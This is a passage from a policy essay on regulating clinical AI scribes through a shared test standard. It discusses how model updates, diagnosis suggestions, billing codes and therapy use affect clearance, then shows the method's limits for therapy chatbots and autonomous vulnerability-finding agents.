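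A monograph would therefore not bring any scribe to market sooner. It would mainly help hospitals and clinics, which now have to judge these products themselves. UC Davis wrote its own survey, Wisconsin built its own monitoring system, and Ontario ran its own tests, but a small practice can't do any of this. One shared test would replace a lot of repeated work and let buyers compare products on the errors that matter. It would add to companies' costs, so they would need a reward for conforming, such as access to public contracts.

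### Three changes to a cleared scribe

If a company's cleared scribe moves to a new version of its supplier's model, it stays in the class, because the draft monograph defines the task and the permitted errors without naming a model. The company puts the new version through the Signed Note Test, registers it and tells its clinics. Testing only the AI's unsigned notes would be cheaper but could mislead. If the new model makes half as many mistakes, doctors may trust it more and read less carefully, and the signed notes may be no better than before.

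Next, the company adds **a feature that suggests diagnoses**. This takes the product outside the class, even if the notes don't change. The Signed Note Test compares a note with a recording of the visit, which doesn't contain the right diagnosis unless the doctor stated it. To check the suggestions, a laboratory would need a different test and evidence of what was actually wrong with each patient. Clinicians in the psychiatric study also worried that AI summaries might unduly influence their reasoning, and a suggested diagnosis would increase that risk.

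Depending on its design, the feature might still avoid FDA review under the exemption for software that advises doctors. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses certain medical signals. A scribe that analysed the sound of a patient's cough for signs of disease would therefore be less likely to qualify than one that used only the conversation. Under the draft, both would need a separate monograph or individual review.

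Billing codes are harder to classify. In Wisconsin, professional coders found that notes written with the scribe matched the final billing diagnosis better than ordinary notes did. Converting a doctor's stated diagnosis into the matching code could reasonably stay in the class if the regulator added it to the permitted outputs and tested it. But proposing a code for a condition that nobody mentioned is suggesting a diagnosis.

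Finally, a company offers the same model as a therapist. No part of the scribe's clearance applies, because the user is now a patient instead of a clinician, the conversation is the treatment, and nobody corrects a harmful answer before it reaches the patient.

### Where the method stops working

Therapy chatbots also have trial evidence, which is better in one respect than the evidence on scribes because it measures patients' health. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among the users who had depression, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, much more than among those on the waiting list.

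A panel could not base a rule for therapy chatbots generally on this trial. A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are not being treated. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger or the chatbot gave an inappropriate answer, and an ordinary app may not provide that supervision. The trial was also too small to assess the worst harms, which are rare. Even if none of the hundred or so users had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as 3%.

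A pass mark for AI therapy would also be much harder to write. A reviewer can check whether a note contains the penicillin allergy that a patient mentioned, but two good therapists may answer the same remark differently, and a reply that helps one person may hurt another three weeks later. A panel could set conditions for some parts of the job, such as recognising a suicidal user and bringing in a human, but the treatment as a whole needs individual review, with a trial of the actual product.

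Unattended search for software flaws is an even worse fit. An AI agent looks for weaknesses in computer systems and tries to exploit them without a person approving each step. Its performance is easy to measure, since it either gets in or doesn't. But while a scribe that does better on its test is safer, a high score for this agent is no evidence of safety, because an agent that is better at finding flaws for a bank's security team is also better at finding them for a thief.

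Whether the agent's work is legitimate depends on who owns the target and what the user does with the result, and a laboratory cannot establish either by testing the software. Networks also differ, so good behaviour on a hundred test systems is poor evidence of how the agent will behave on the next one, where a mistake could shut down a hospital before anyone notices. A regulator could still publish conditions on who may run such an agent, with whose permission and under what supervision. Those conditions would license the operator, and somebody would have to check each applicant before the agent started work.
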